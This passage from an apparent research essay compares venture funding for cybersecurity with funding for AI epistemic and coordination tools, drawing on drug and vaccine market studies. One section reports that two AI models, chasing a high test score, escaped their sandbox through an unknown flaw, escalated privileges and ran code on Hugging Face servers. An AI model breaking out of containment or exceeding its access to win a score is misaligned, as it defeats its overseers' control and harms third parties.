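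Finnveden also proposed past-casting, which tests a forecasting method on events that have already happened, using a model that has not seen them. This is difficult because a news article from March may contain a correction from June, which gives the model information about the future. He noted that one research team had dealt with this by using only a few websites with dates it could trust, which excluded most of the web. A more ambitious approach would train a model on its data in chronological order. A developer has to commit to that before an expensive training run starts, so someone has to do the small trials early.

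These choices don't completely avoid the problems he described. His main worry about automatic question-writing was that the models of 2024 might not be quite good enough, and that the work could be significantly easier with the next generation. He also saw some value in gains that don't last, because the people who produce them learn how to improve later models faster.

Past-casting seems to have been a reasonable choice. In April 2026, he and Owen Cotton-Barratt still cited models with strict historical cutoffs as an example of what might be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting. Companies had apparently not filled this gap in the intervening 19 months, despite having strong reasons to improve forecasting.

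### What becomes scarce when AI does the development

*AI for AI for Epistemics*, published by Forethought, makes that suggestion. It starts from the premise that AI is doing a growing share of the development work that many epistemic tools still need. As that share grows, the paper predicts that progress will depend increasingly on computing power, on whether people adopt and trust the tools, and on whether developers can check quality.

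Checking whether a tool's answers are right is easiest in forecasting, because the outcome eventually becomes known. It is much harder for an AI system that tries to clarify a philosophical question. People may prefer a satisfying explanation to a correct one, and a system trained on their ratings will then learn to give satisfying explanations. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think developers can make most tools fairly useful without solving this problem, by relying on the generally sensible judgement of the underlying models. They expect the problem to matter when developers try to make a tool very good.

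One solution is to ask people for more judgements, but these get relatively more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore recommend starting to collect them now, for instance by building a dataset of wise decisions or recording how researchers argue with one another. Funding for this work is less exposed to automation than funding for programming, because automation can't shorten the time it takes to record ten years of discussion.

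Their argument supports two different predictions about who will build epistemic tools. A small charity might be able to build what once required investors if development becomes cheap. But if computing power becomes the main constraint, the organizations that own the most of it might decide what gets built.

### What cheaper programming has changed so far

There is plenty of evidence that small groups can now build prototypes. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes an event that the charitable funding platform held with Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was current. About 40 people came, and after eight hours judges looked at nine projects and split $10,000 among three winners. One winning pair built a program that looks for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper, and ran it on 100 papers. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit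 told participants they could get a working demonstration by pasting a project description into a coding assistant and telling it to continue five times.

Some teams had nothing working to show at the end, and the organizers admitted that the projects had no clear path to deployment. Stuhlmüller thought the main challenge would be telling whether a tool improves people's thinking.

Coding agents have become more capable since then. Anthropic, which sells the agent Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated, by comparison with freelance job postings, that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. This is a vendor's estimate of what its own customers attempt, so it is weak evidence of how many products they finished.

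The best evidence on finished products comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved changes to their code 180% more often, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

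Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, invented version of their model shows what this implies. Let *A* be the code that AI helps to produce and *H* the human effort spent on it afterward, with equal weight on each:

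output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Any further increase has to come from people doing more of the later work, or from AI taking over some of it.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and the Google Play Store. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any, and a growing share never reach a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra applications are poor or people take time to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies buy for internal use, which includes many security tools.

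For a donor, cheap code solves only part of the problem. The reliability record still needs readers, and there may still be operating costs. If an AI check costs two cents and a social network carries 50 million posts a day, checking all of them costs $1 million a day.

A request for donations on the same platform gives a sense of what a small team still lacks. Manifund's *Auditable claim extraction and comparison of claims across scientific literature* describes a tool that extracts claims from research articles and traces each one to its source. The team wants money to cover AI usage fees, hire human experts to audit the tool, and pay its software engineer, who works on the project more than 40 hours a week on top of a full-time job at another company.

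Faster programming also helps the company the donor is trying to beat. If AI halves everyone's development time in the invented timeline, the donor's tool arrives in month 5 and the company's in month 9. The grant then changes the outcome only if the danger comes in the four months between them, half the original gap.

### Who decides when computing power is the limit

The other prediction is mostly about the future. James Tillman gives one reason to take it seriously in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). He argues that some models now keep performing better as users spend more computing power on a task, even well beyond the most used on any task in training. He expects AI companies to spend huge amounts this way as they race toward particular goals. If so, an organization with a thousand times the budget could get a much better tool from the same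 model.

Tillman thinks extra computing power probably helps most where small steps forward are easy to recognize, such as in mathematics and cyber operations. This would favor security tools over epistemic ones for a reason unrelated to customer demand. An AI system searching for a software flaw can test whether its attack works, but one studying whether a treaty will hold has no such test. Tillman expects the benefits to spread, however, as AI gets better at noticing subtle progress.

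A reader of *AI for epistemics*, an April 2026 article by Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, similarly complained that current AI was speeding up mathematics, programming and even the manipulation of people, which all give quick feedback, while helping little with philosophy, long-range strategy or economics. Another reader expected general reasoning to improve because developers are trying several ways to fix its weaknesses. The LessWrong reader who raised the objection about capabilities hoped that businesses would come to demand systems that are correct rather than merely pleasant to use. Such demand seems plausible where errors cost a business money within months, but it wouldn't reward accuracy about remote or disputed questions.

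Both predictions could be right for different levels of quality. A small group can already make a moderately useful tool on top of a general model. The best version may need far more computing power than any charity can buy, so Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want to interest AI companies, governments and major philanthropists in epistemic tools before the tools need that much. A donor might then achieve more by persuading a company to reserve computing power for such a tool than by paying programmers to write it.

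The change could also remove an advantage that careful organizations have now. Tracking misinformation well takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, and Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think responsible organizations tend to have more of both. Computing power is more equally available, so a group with a political agenda could build an equally impressive tracker. They conclude that this may make work on honest trackers more urgent.

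### Early tools that keep their users' trust

In the timeline, the donor's head start ends in month 18, but it could last much longer if users stay with the first tool they come to trust. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden call the harmful version of this "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and a widely used tool gains more trust, so an early but mediocre tool could hold its position after better ones appear. Its maker would also have a commercial reason to let the tool praise itself and disparage its rivals.

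Suppose a company releases a poor fact-checker in month 6 and a better, donor-funded one follows in month 10. If 20 million people already use the company's product to decide which sources to believe, few of them may ever try the better one. The four-month delay would then lose the better tool far more than four months of use. But if the good tool came first, it could keep its users when a worse commercial one came out, and the grant's effect would last.

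The worry predates the 2026 article. Gooen (2025) labelled *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* speculative fiction. It imagines people falling into self-reinforcing cycles of false belief that AI systems oversee. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argue more generally that people with good sources of information are better at recognizing other good sources, while people with bad ones find it harder to improve, as when a cult cuts its members off from relatives who question it. They acknowledge that self-correcting forces also exist.

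It is unclear whether AI tools will hold their users this firmly. In the app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, newcomers struggle to find an audience, but that could also be because their products are weak. Any tool may also find it hard to win users' trust in the first place. One reader of Forethought's newsletter thought a major question for some of these tools was whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. Forethought replied that this may still hold back some applications.

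Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden do not think fear of lock-in is a reason for donors to wait until they can fund something excellent. They argue that some tool will get the advantage of being first in any case, so if the people who worry most about lock-in hold back, the advantage will go to people who worry less.

They would rather let people inspect how a tool reached its answers and measure how it behaves, so that disputes about its reliability have some chance of being settled. They also suggest that organizations with good incentives, which may not have the money to build the best tools, could publish evaluations of other people's tools. This would probably cost less and would give larger developers a reason to do better. An evaluator still needs some way of knowing which answers are right, and it has to earn readers' trust before the tools it evaluates have settled that question.

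## Investment figures for security tools and for epistemic and coordination tools

If private investment follows earnings, security tools should receive far more of it than epistemic and coordination tools. Estimates of what cybersecurity companies raised in 2025 range from $14 billion to $21 billion. The Future of Life Foundation's stipends for epistemic and coordination projects were at most $50,000 a person. The gap is very large by any measure, but its size depends on which companies count as makers of epistemic and coordination tools. Most of the security money also goes toward protecting company networks, which is only indirectly connected to the survival of civilization.

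### How much cybersecurity companies raised

Young companies sell shares to investors in successive rounds, starting with a small seed round and continuing through Series A, Series B and so on. The recruitment firm Pinpoint Search Group counted $13.97 billion raised by cybersecurity companies in 392 rounds in 2025, 47% more than in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Secured $14 Billion in Funding in 2025* (2026). Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026) reports $20.7 billion in 820 rounds. Momentum is an investment bank that advises security companies on sales and fundraising, so it benefits when the market looks strong.

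The two firms' figures for 2026 are closer. Momentum counted $7.5 billion in 383 rounds from January to June, and Pinpoint's figures imply about $7.4 billion for the same months. JNS's *Made in Israel* (2026) gives Pinpoint's total for January to September as $12.7 billion, and Jewish News' *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding* (2026) gives its figure for July to September as $5.26 billion.

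Whether investment is growing also depends on the source. Pinpoint's nine-month total for 2026 is 91% of its total for all of 2025, so 2026 will probably be the larger year. Doubling Momentum's first-half total gives $15 billion for 2026, well below its 2025 figure.

Counts of cybersecurity funding in the first quarter of 2026 ranged from $3.8 billion to $5 billion. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Financing Surges 33% Year-Over-Year to $3.8B in Q1 2026* (2026) gave the lowest figure two days after the quarter ended. Pinpoint's figure of $4.62 billion followed within a week, according to Security Point Break's *Cybersecurity Funding Doubles to $4.6 Billion in First Quarter* (2026). The highest figure comes from Zabelin and Allaway's *2026年一季度网络安全风险投资趋势* (2026), a copy on a Chinese website of a report by the data company PitchBook.

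Part of the difference arises because companies announce some rounds late. By the end of June, Momentum had raised its figure for the quarter to $4.0 billion. Its total for 2025 rose much more. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that total in January as $18 billion in 734 rounds, and Momentum later added 86 rounds and almost $3 billion.

The trackers also define the industry differently. Momentum's 2026 total includes $200 million for Coralogix, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, and another tracker could reasonably leave it out. A few such decisions matter because so much of the money goes into large rounds. Tenex, which uses AI to detect and respond to attacks, raised $250 million on the last day of March. Five rounds of that size would exceed the difference between the lowest and highest totals.

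The share going to AI is even harder to measure. Momentum classifies only 79 of the 383 rounds in the first half of 2026 as AI security, but those rounds raised about $3.0 billion, or 40% of the money. According to PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025), companies building AI-driven security tools accounted for 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025. These figures are compatible, because an established kind of product that now uses AI can count as AI-driven without belonging to Momentum's segment.

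### What the security money buys

Momentum's AI security segment includes products that protect AI systems, for example by controlling which files a company's AI assistant can open, and products that use AI to protect ordinary systems. Cyera, which raised $600 million in June, mainly sells the first kind, and Tenex mainly sells the second.

Investors seem to follow what companies plan to buy. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* (2026) describes a comparison of 98 security startups that raised seed money in 2025 with the spending plans of 3,887 executives. AI ranked first among both the startups and the spending plans. The match was looser for cloud security and network security, which ranked second and third in the budgets but had fewer startups working only on them.

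Commercial demand is working as the theory predicts, but buyers are choosing tools that protect their own companies. Momentum's report highlights twelve large rounds from the first half of 2026, which total about $2.7 billion, more than a third of the money it counted. Two of the companies, Claroty and Dream, make products that protect critical infrastructure such as industrial systems. They raised $410 million, or 15% of the twelve rounds' total. By Momentum's descriptions, none of the twelve companies mainly protects the weights of advanced AI models, repairs shared open-source code or screens for pathogens. Momentum chose these rounds because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample.

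Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Only a few companies own weights whose theft would endanger the public, so a vendor specializing in weight protection would have few customers. These companies can buy general security products and build the rest themselves, and neither kind of spending would count as venture investment in weight security.

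Pathogen screening is outside the cybersecurity industry, so a count of cybersecurity deals would miss it no matter who funded it. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences. Two well-known tools for this, SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, are free and made by nonprofits.

Protecting a company and protecting the world are harder to separate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) reports figures from the investment firm DataTribe for the second quarter of 2026. AI security was the largest category of cybersecurity seed deals, at close to a quarter of the total, and all but one of the companies in it were trying to secure agents. Their usual product limits what an agent can read, change or spend, and businesses buy it to avoid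 leaks and accidents. The same limits could contain an agent that pursued aims its developers did not intend. DataTribe's figures suggest the limits help with ordinary incidents, since giving agents only the access they needed cut the rate of security incidents from more than two thirds to below 20%.

Agent security tools that work for a bank would not necessarily contain a much more capable system. The bank's supplier has to stop agents that follow bad instructions or make mistakes, but an AI developer may have to stop one that searches for unknown flaws in the barrier containing it. Agent security is still probably the part of the venture capital boom most directly relevant to existential risk.

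Investment in security tools may also help build coordination tools. Several of the data security companies that raised money in late 2025 worked on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted. Banks could use it to analyse records without exposing them. An automated treaty inspector might use the same method to check a rival's records without reading them, so customers who care only about privacy could pay for part of a coordination tool.

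### Shared code after Heartbleed and Log4j

Users of open-source code can free ride on whoever pays to repair it. Two famous flaws showed how little funding some widely used programs had received.

The first flaw, Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. It was in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt traffic. One computer could check that its connection to another was working by sending a short message and stating its length, and the other would send the message back. The faulty versions did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

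Steve Marquess, who handled the money for the foundation behind OpenSSL, wrote that month that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from support contracts, but only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies responded by pledging about $3.9 million over three years to important open-source projects. Some of the first money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

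The second flaw was in Log4j, a free, volunteer-maintained component that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, security researchers revealed that Log4j treated certain text in the recorded events as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. If a program recorded failed logins, an attacker could type the text into its login form. In 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

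Industry groups then drew up a two-year plan to improve open-source security at a cost of about $150 million, and companies initially pledged about $30 million. In both cases, large firms paid only after the flaw had embarrassed them, though they had been using the code for years. The second response was larger than the first but still a small fraction of what investors put into security startups that year.

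Investors have since found a part of this problem that earns money. Chainguard sells businesses maintained copies of open-source programs with the known security flaws fixed, an arrangement that resembles the port dues that paid for British lighthouses. The company raised another $280 million in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025), more than 70 times what the companies pledged after Heartbleed.

The private service still leaves a gap in the upkeep of the original code, especially of components too small or too dull to support a business. A business pays Chainguard to keep its own copies up to date, and people who use the free version benefit only if the repairs reach the original project. A volunteer who maintains an obscure component has nothing similar to sell. Some public money now goes to this upkeep, and a German government fund has paid for maintenance on Log4j. IFP's proposal to rewrite vulnerable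 open-source code at scale is aimed at the remaining gap.

### What epistemic and coordination tools received

PitchBook sorts the deals of the 15 most successful venture firms into about 30 segments. These firms' seed and other early-stage deals totaled $33.1 billion in 2025, of which about $1.7 billion went to information security (Riccio 2026, *Emerging Tech Indicator*). No segment covers forecasting, fact-checking or deliberation. The segments with the closest names are communication and collaboration ($76 million) and media and events ($40 million), but both probably contain mostly ordinary business and entertainment products.

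A few companies in the AI segment are relevant. Aaru, whose software simulates and predicts events, raised $50 million, and humans& raised a $480 million seed round to develop models that collaborate with people. Neither company's product is clearly an existential-security tool. A business that buys Aaru's predictions has good reason to keep them from competitors. Better collaboration software could help rival governments negotiate, but its first customers are more likely to be companies organizing their own staff.

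The table compares these sums with some of the donor money. Its donor rows cover individual programmes and one broad estimate, so adding them would not give total donor funding.

| What received the money | Amount | Who counted or paid | What the figure includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity companies, 2025 | $14.0bn | Pinpoint, in SecurityWeek | 392 rounds | Acquisitions and companies' own research budgets |
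| Cybersecurity companies, 2025 | $20.7bn | Momentum Cyber | 820 rounds, some added after the year ended | The same |
| AI security companies, January–June 2026 | $3.0bn | Momentum Cyber | 79 rounds for tools that protect AI or use it for defence | AI products in other security segments |
| Information security, 2025 | $1.7bn | Riccio | Early-stage deals of 15 leading investors | Later rounds and other investors' deals |
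| Communication, collaboration, media and events, 2025 | $116m | Riccio | The same investors' early-stage deals, probably few of them for epistemic tools | Relevant companies in the AI segment |
| humans& and Aaru, late 2025 | $530m | Riccio | Two private companies whose products might count | Smaller and less visible companies |
| Research on AI misuse and misalignment, 2025 | About $100m | IFP's estimate | Technical research, much of which produces no tool | Epistemic and coordination work outside that field |
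| Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning | $25,000–$50,000 a person | Future of Life Foundation | Stipends for twelve weeks | Any later support for the projects |
| AI for Epistemics Hackathon | $10,000 | Manifund | Prizes for three winning projects | The participants' unpaid time |

A full total of donor funding would have to include grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and national research agencies. It would also require classifying each grant, which is often difficult. For example, a university grant for research on reasoning in language models might produce a better fact-checker or only a more capable model.

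The gap would remain large even if that total were far too low. A generous assumption is that epistemic and coordination tools received about $100 million in 2025, as much as IFP estimates for all technical research on AI misuse and misalignment. Cybersecurity companies would still have raised between 140 and 207 times as much. At $300 million, the lower ratio would be about 47. Paying a hundred fellows the Future of Life Foundation's highest stipend would cost $5 million, and Cyera raised 120 times that in June 2026 alone.

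The classification of commercial companies matters much more. Counting humans& as a coordination tool would add almost five times the assumed $100 million. Counting every general-purpose AI assistant as an epistemic tool, because people use assistants to check claims, could add billions and might reverse the comparison. Investors would have provided most of that money without any interest in epistemic tools, just as Google funded the transformer through its work on search.

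The figures therefore support a narrower claim than the one about whole clusters. Investors readily fund prediction and collaboration tools that a business can use privately. They have shown much less interest in tools that would mainly benefit the public, such as the reliability record, whose makers could expect very little revenue.

Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) cites DataTribe's guidance that raising a strong Series A round now takes close to $3 million in yearly recurring revenue, up from a rule of thumb of about $1 million a few years ago. In the invented example, the public reliability record earned $200,000 a year, so it would need 15 times as many paying readers to reach $3 million. The security scanner would reach it with 150 of its 500 customers.

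### Whether money followed the attack on Hugging Face

Nielsen's account of the de Havilland Comet suggests that markets respond well to immediate and visible harm. Heartbleed and Log4j prompted donations in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is another test of this, because the danger it revealed was closer to those that worry existential risk researchers.

Two OpenAI models trying to get a high score on a test escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was running them. They used a previously unknown flaw in the isolation software, gave themselves more privileges, and used exposed login details to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts shared AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

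Pinpoint's total for July to September was $5.26 billion, nearly double the previous quarter's and the highest since 2022. Three other facts suggest that the increase was not simply a response to the attack, although it looks like one.

Monthly totals varied widely before the attack. Momentum Cyber counted $348 million in April, $365 million in May and $2.8 billion in June. Its *Cybersecurity Monthly Market Review* (2026) put July at $2.5 billion across 62 rounds, 11% fewer rounds than the monthly average for the previous twelve months. The third quarter also looks stronger because April and May were so weak.

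A few large rounds account for much of the increase, and the companies that raised them were already growing before July. Cyera and Island raised $400 million each. Cyera's raise extended a round it had announced in June, so its investors had at least begun to commit before anyone knew about the attack.

Finally, the number of new security companies did not rise. DataTribe counted slightly fewer cybersecurity seed deals in the third quarter than in the second, the second fall in a row, while seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years. If the attack had led investors to seek out security startups, cybersecurity should have done better than other industries at the seed stage. DataTribe warns that two quarters of decline may be ordinary variation.

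AI security's share of cybersecurity seed deals rose from close to a quarter in the second quarter to more than a third in the third, and most of the new companies were again working on agents. If, for example, investors made 100 seed deals in the second quarter and 95 in the third, AI security deals would have risen from about 24 to about 34, while all other security deals would have fallen from about 76 to about 61. Money would have moved within cybersecurity, with little sign of extra money coming in.

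Some of that movement was already under way. Notable Capital (2026), an investor in security companies, published a survey in May in which more than 70% of security chiefs said their companies already used AI agents. More than half called their tools for securing AI early-stage or immature. This demand would have favoured agent security even without an attack.

The attack may also have made buyers more willing to sign contracts, which would show up in revenue before investment. Help Net Security predicts that businesses will buy controls for agents the first time an agent deletes a working database overnight. That would be a quick, obvious loss for the customer, as the Comet crashes were for passengers. But in the Hugging Face case, the flaw was in an AI developer's own testing environment, and another company suffered the intrusion. Selling permission controls to banks would not fix such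 a flaw unless the developer also bought them.

The new companies may also be doing much the same work. Around 20 of the 26 disclosed funding rounds of Israeli security companies in the quarter involved AI agents, machine identities or AI infrastructure. The Israeli news site CTech, which collected the figures, noted that many of the startups are tackling similar problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani's model predicts this kind of crowding when many teams compete to solve the same valuable problem.

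### Why the totals understate and overstate demand

Investors fund companies based on expected future sales, so investment can exceed what customers are willing to pay. Investment figures also exclude most of what customers already pay. Notable Capital quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate of $151 billion for the 2025 cybersecurity market, which is seven to eleven times that year's venture investment.

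Established companies use part of their revenue to develop new tools. Momentum lists 25 publicly traded security companies with combined expected revenue of about $60 billion in 2026. It reports that such companies typically spend between 17% of revenue (slow-growing companies) and 29% (fast-growing ones) on research and development. Applying those shares gives about $13 billion a year, nearly as much as Pinpoint's total for venture investment in 2025. This rough estimate suggests that counting only venture rounds misses perhaps half of the private money for developing security tools.

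Counts of venture rounds also omit other spending on epistemic tools, which is harder to estimate than for security tools. AI companies spend their own money on making their models more accurate, businesses buy market research, legal analysis and forecasts, and a bank may employ its own team of forecasters. The counts exclude public spending on both kinds of tools, including the work of government statisticians and security agencies.

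These totals don't show what would have existed without the money, or whether the security boom drew people away from other protective tools. Ofer Schreiber of the investment firm YL Ventures told JNS that Israeli security companies benefit from a concentration of founders who understand both attackers and business customers. Many learned the trade during years of military service. Few of these founders would probably have built deliberation platforms if investors had stopped funding cybersecurity.

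Capital moves between industries more easily than expertise does, but cybersecurity takes only a small part of it. American companies in all industries raised $412.7 billion from venture investors in the first half of 2026, according to Axios (2026). Even if all of the $7.5 billion that Momentum reported had gone to American companies, cybersecurity would have received less than 2% of the total. A deliberation startup that cannot raise money is therefore competing with the whole technology industry, and with AI developers most of all, so a smaller security industry would do little to help it. The startup would need a customer. Cases where payment rose for some products and stayed the same for others can show whether payment changes what companies build.

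## Experiments and natural experiments on demand

Good products attract customers, so strong demand may be a result of invention rather than its cause. Customers bought a lot of security software in the same years that investors funded it heavily, but that doesn't prove that sales attracted the investment. A better test is a natural experiment, an event that raises payment for some products but not others, for reasons unrelated to their quality. Some of the clearest examples come from medicine, where records of trials and approvals go back decades.

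### An ageing population and new drugs

Between 1970 and 2000, American baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, so the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by middle-aged people grew. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used this shift to test whether companies bring out more drugs for growing markets.

Acemoglu and Linn sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept those shares fixed and let only each age group's total income change. As a hypothetical example, suppose people under 30 spend 0.1% of their income on heart drugs and people aged 30 to 60 spend 0.5%. If the younger group's income falls from $1,000 billion to $900 billion and the older group's rises from $2,000 billion to $2,200 billion,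 the potential market grows from $11 billion to $11.9 billion, or 8%. A better heart drug would raise actual sales but wouldn't change this estimate of the potential market.

Acemoglu and Linn compared these potential markets with the number of drugs that American regulators approved in each five-year period, controlling for lasting differences between drug categories and for changes that affected every category at once. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 4% more new non-generic drugs. The number of drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, a stricter measure of invention, increased almost as much.

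A 4% response to a 1% change is more plausible than it sounds, because actual use of the drugs also grew by about 4% for each 1% of potential growth. The number of new drugs therefore seems to have risen roughly in line with use. The sums of money are plausible too. One extra drug in a typical category required a 2.5% larger potential market, an increase Acemoglu and Linn valued at about $1.5 billion over fifteen years, compared with a development cost of around $800 million.

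The table shows the estimated percentage increase in new drugs for a 1% larger potential market under different checks, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Version of the estimate | All new drugs except generics | Drugs with a new active ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.8 (1.2) | 3.5 (1.2) |
| Allowing for years of life lost to the diseases | 3.6 (1.7) | 3.6 (1.8) |
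| Allowing for federal research grants | 3.9 (1.2) | 3.6 (1.2) |
| Giving every category equal weight | 1.8 (1.6) | 4.6 (2.0) |
| Leaving out antibiotics | 1.7 (2.0) | 4.1 (2.6) |
| Allowing each major drug group its own time trend | 2.9 (5.1) | 7.6 (5.8) |

Acemoglu and Linn used years of life lost as a rough measure of medical need. Controlling for it barely changed the estimated effect of market size, and need had no significant effect of its own, although the measure ignores deaths after age 65. The evidence is weaker in the last three rows. Populations age so steadily that the effect of aging is hard to separate from other steady trends, such as progress in the science of heart disease. The study gives good reason to think that more customers lead to more drugs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

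The 4% figure also describes how research is divided among categories, not the total amount of research. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped controlling for changes common to all categories, the response fell to about 0.2%. The division among categories is the right thing to measure for existential-security tools, since the claim is about the mix of tools.

Their theoretical model gives a reason not to apply the 4% figure to products with almost no paying customers. Companies in the model enter research until the expected profit only just covers the cost, which gives

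new drugs per year = δ × π − r

Here π is the yearly profit of the company with the best drug, δ is the number of discoveries that a dollar of research produces per year, and r is the interest rate. If the right-hand side is negative, nobody does any research. The hypothetical reliability record earns 4% of its building cost each year, so at an interest rate of 5% the formula gives 0.04 − 0.05 and no company tries to build it. With 10% more paying readers, the result would still be negative, so no company would try.

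### Three vaccine policies

An ageing population changes demand slowly and without anyone deciding to pay more. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three deliberate policy decisions. In 1986, the United States set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits over side effects. In 1991, health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. None of these policies followed a technical breakthrough. Officials wanted more people to get existing vaccines, but each policy also made developing new ones more profitable.

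Finkelstein counted the clinical trials begun between 1983 and 1999 for six diseases or disease groups that the policies affected and 26 that they didn't. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. Afterward they started 1.2 to 1.3 more a year than the trend for the other diseases would predict. The increase didn't begin before the policies, and it lasted to the end of the data. From the seventh year, regulators also approved 0.3 to 0.4 more vaccines a year for each affected disease.

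The response was small compared with the expected increase in sales. The hepatitis B policy raised expected sales by $518 million a year and the flu policy by $98 million, while a trial cost about $16 million. Finkelstein calculated that each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about 6 cents a year of extra research and development. At that rate, a new market worth $10 million a year would attract only $600,000 a year of research and development. Software spending might respond more, since listed security companies spend a much larger share of their revenue on research and development, but an extra dollar of sales may add less to that spending than the average dollar.

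Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or in animal tests, which come before clinical trials. Vaccine companies routinely shelve candidates that work but wouldn't be profitable, and the policies apparently led them to revive some. In the first three years, established companies began almost all the extra trials. A critic of vaccine purchase commitments concluded in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* that only large firms respond to such an inducement and that small ones join later if a larger market lasts. Finkelstein found that newer companies accounted for more of the response after seven years, but she couldn't tell whether they were testing new discoveries or old ones.

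Many epistemic tools are like the shelved vaccines in that someone has built a prototype, as teams did at the 2025 hackathon, but nobody has a reason to finish it. New customers could change that fairly quickly. But they might do little for an automated treaty inspector that depends on a method nobody has invented yet. Researchers would probably need grants for the early work on such a tool, and customers would come later.

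Some of the extra research was wasted. The best hepatitis B vaccine already prevented about 95% of cases, and the new policy brought vaccination close to its practical limit, so the companies running new trials could do little except take sales from each other. Finkelstein estimated that waste at $20 million a year, compared with a yearly benefit of $7.2 billion from vaccinating the infants.

Flu vaccines had more room to improve, because the best one was only 58% effective. Finkelstein credited the policy with a nasal vaccine that regulators approved in 2003, and valued the vaccine at $4.3 billion a year, more than the policy's direct benefit. But she assumed that regulators would soon approve it for the elderly. Twenty years later its American licence still covered only people under 50, so the benefit she expected from that approval never arrived. A stronger injected vaccine for older people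 followed in 2009, though its link to the 1993 policy is uncertain.

Vaccination rates among the elderly were already climbing, and the flu policy may have barely raised them. Companies invested based on the sales they expected. A promise of payment can therefore start development before anyone buys anything, as long as companies believe the promise.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to prove

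A product can have plenty of willing customers and still attract too little research if it takes many years to show that it works. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) examined this problem in cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*. Companies usually apply for a patent before they test a drug on people, and the patent's term runs during the trials. A company can recover its costs if a 20-year patent has 16 years left when the drug goes on sale, but it probably won't start the trials if only three years would be left. Impatient investors would produce the same bias against long trials even without patents.

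Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer end sooner because researchers don't have to wait as long to see whether patients live longer. To separate the effect of trial length from differences in medical need, Budish and colleagues compared cancers of the blood with other cancers. The comparison works, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, because researchers can usually test drugs for leukaemia and lymphoma against a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts survival. These trials therefore need not take longer when patients live longer.

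According to IFP's summary of the results, regulators relied on surrogate endpoints in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and 53% of approvals for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment in research. Each year taken off the time to market raised research spending by an estimated 7% to 23%. Williams (2019) estimated in a later presentation, *What inventions are we missing?*, that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing drugs, a loss of $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

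These estimates assume that other cancers would have seen the same gains as blood cancers if their trials had been as short, but blood cancers may have been easier to treat. Williams also cautioned against drawing direct conclusions about patent policy from the estimates, since either impatience or patent terms could produce the pattern.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Patients with most of these cancers live longer than patients with stomach or liver cancer, which seems to contradict Budish and colleagues. But breast and prostate cancer are also very common, so market size could explain the pattern. A company could also run many breast cancer trials and still choose mostly late-stage patients, as Budish and colleagues would predict.

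Makers of AI tools seldom depend on patents, but they also have limited time to earn money before a newer model makes a tool obsolete. A system that estimates the risk of a catastrophe would probably lose its market long before anyone could show that its estimates were accurate.

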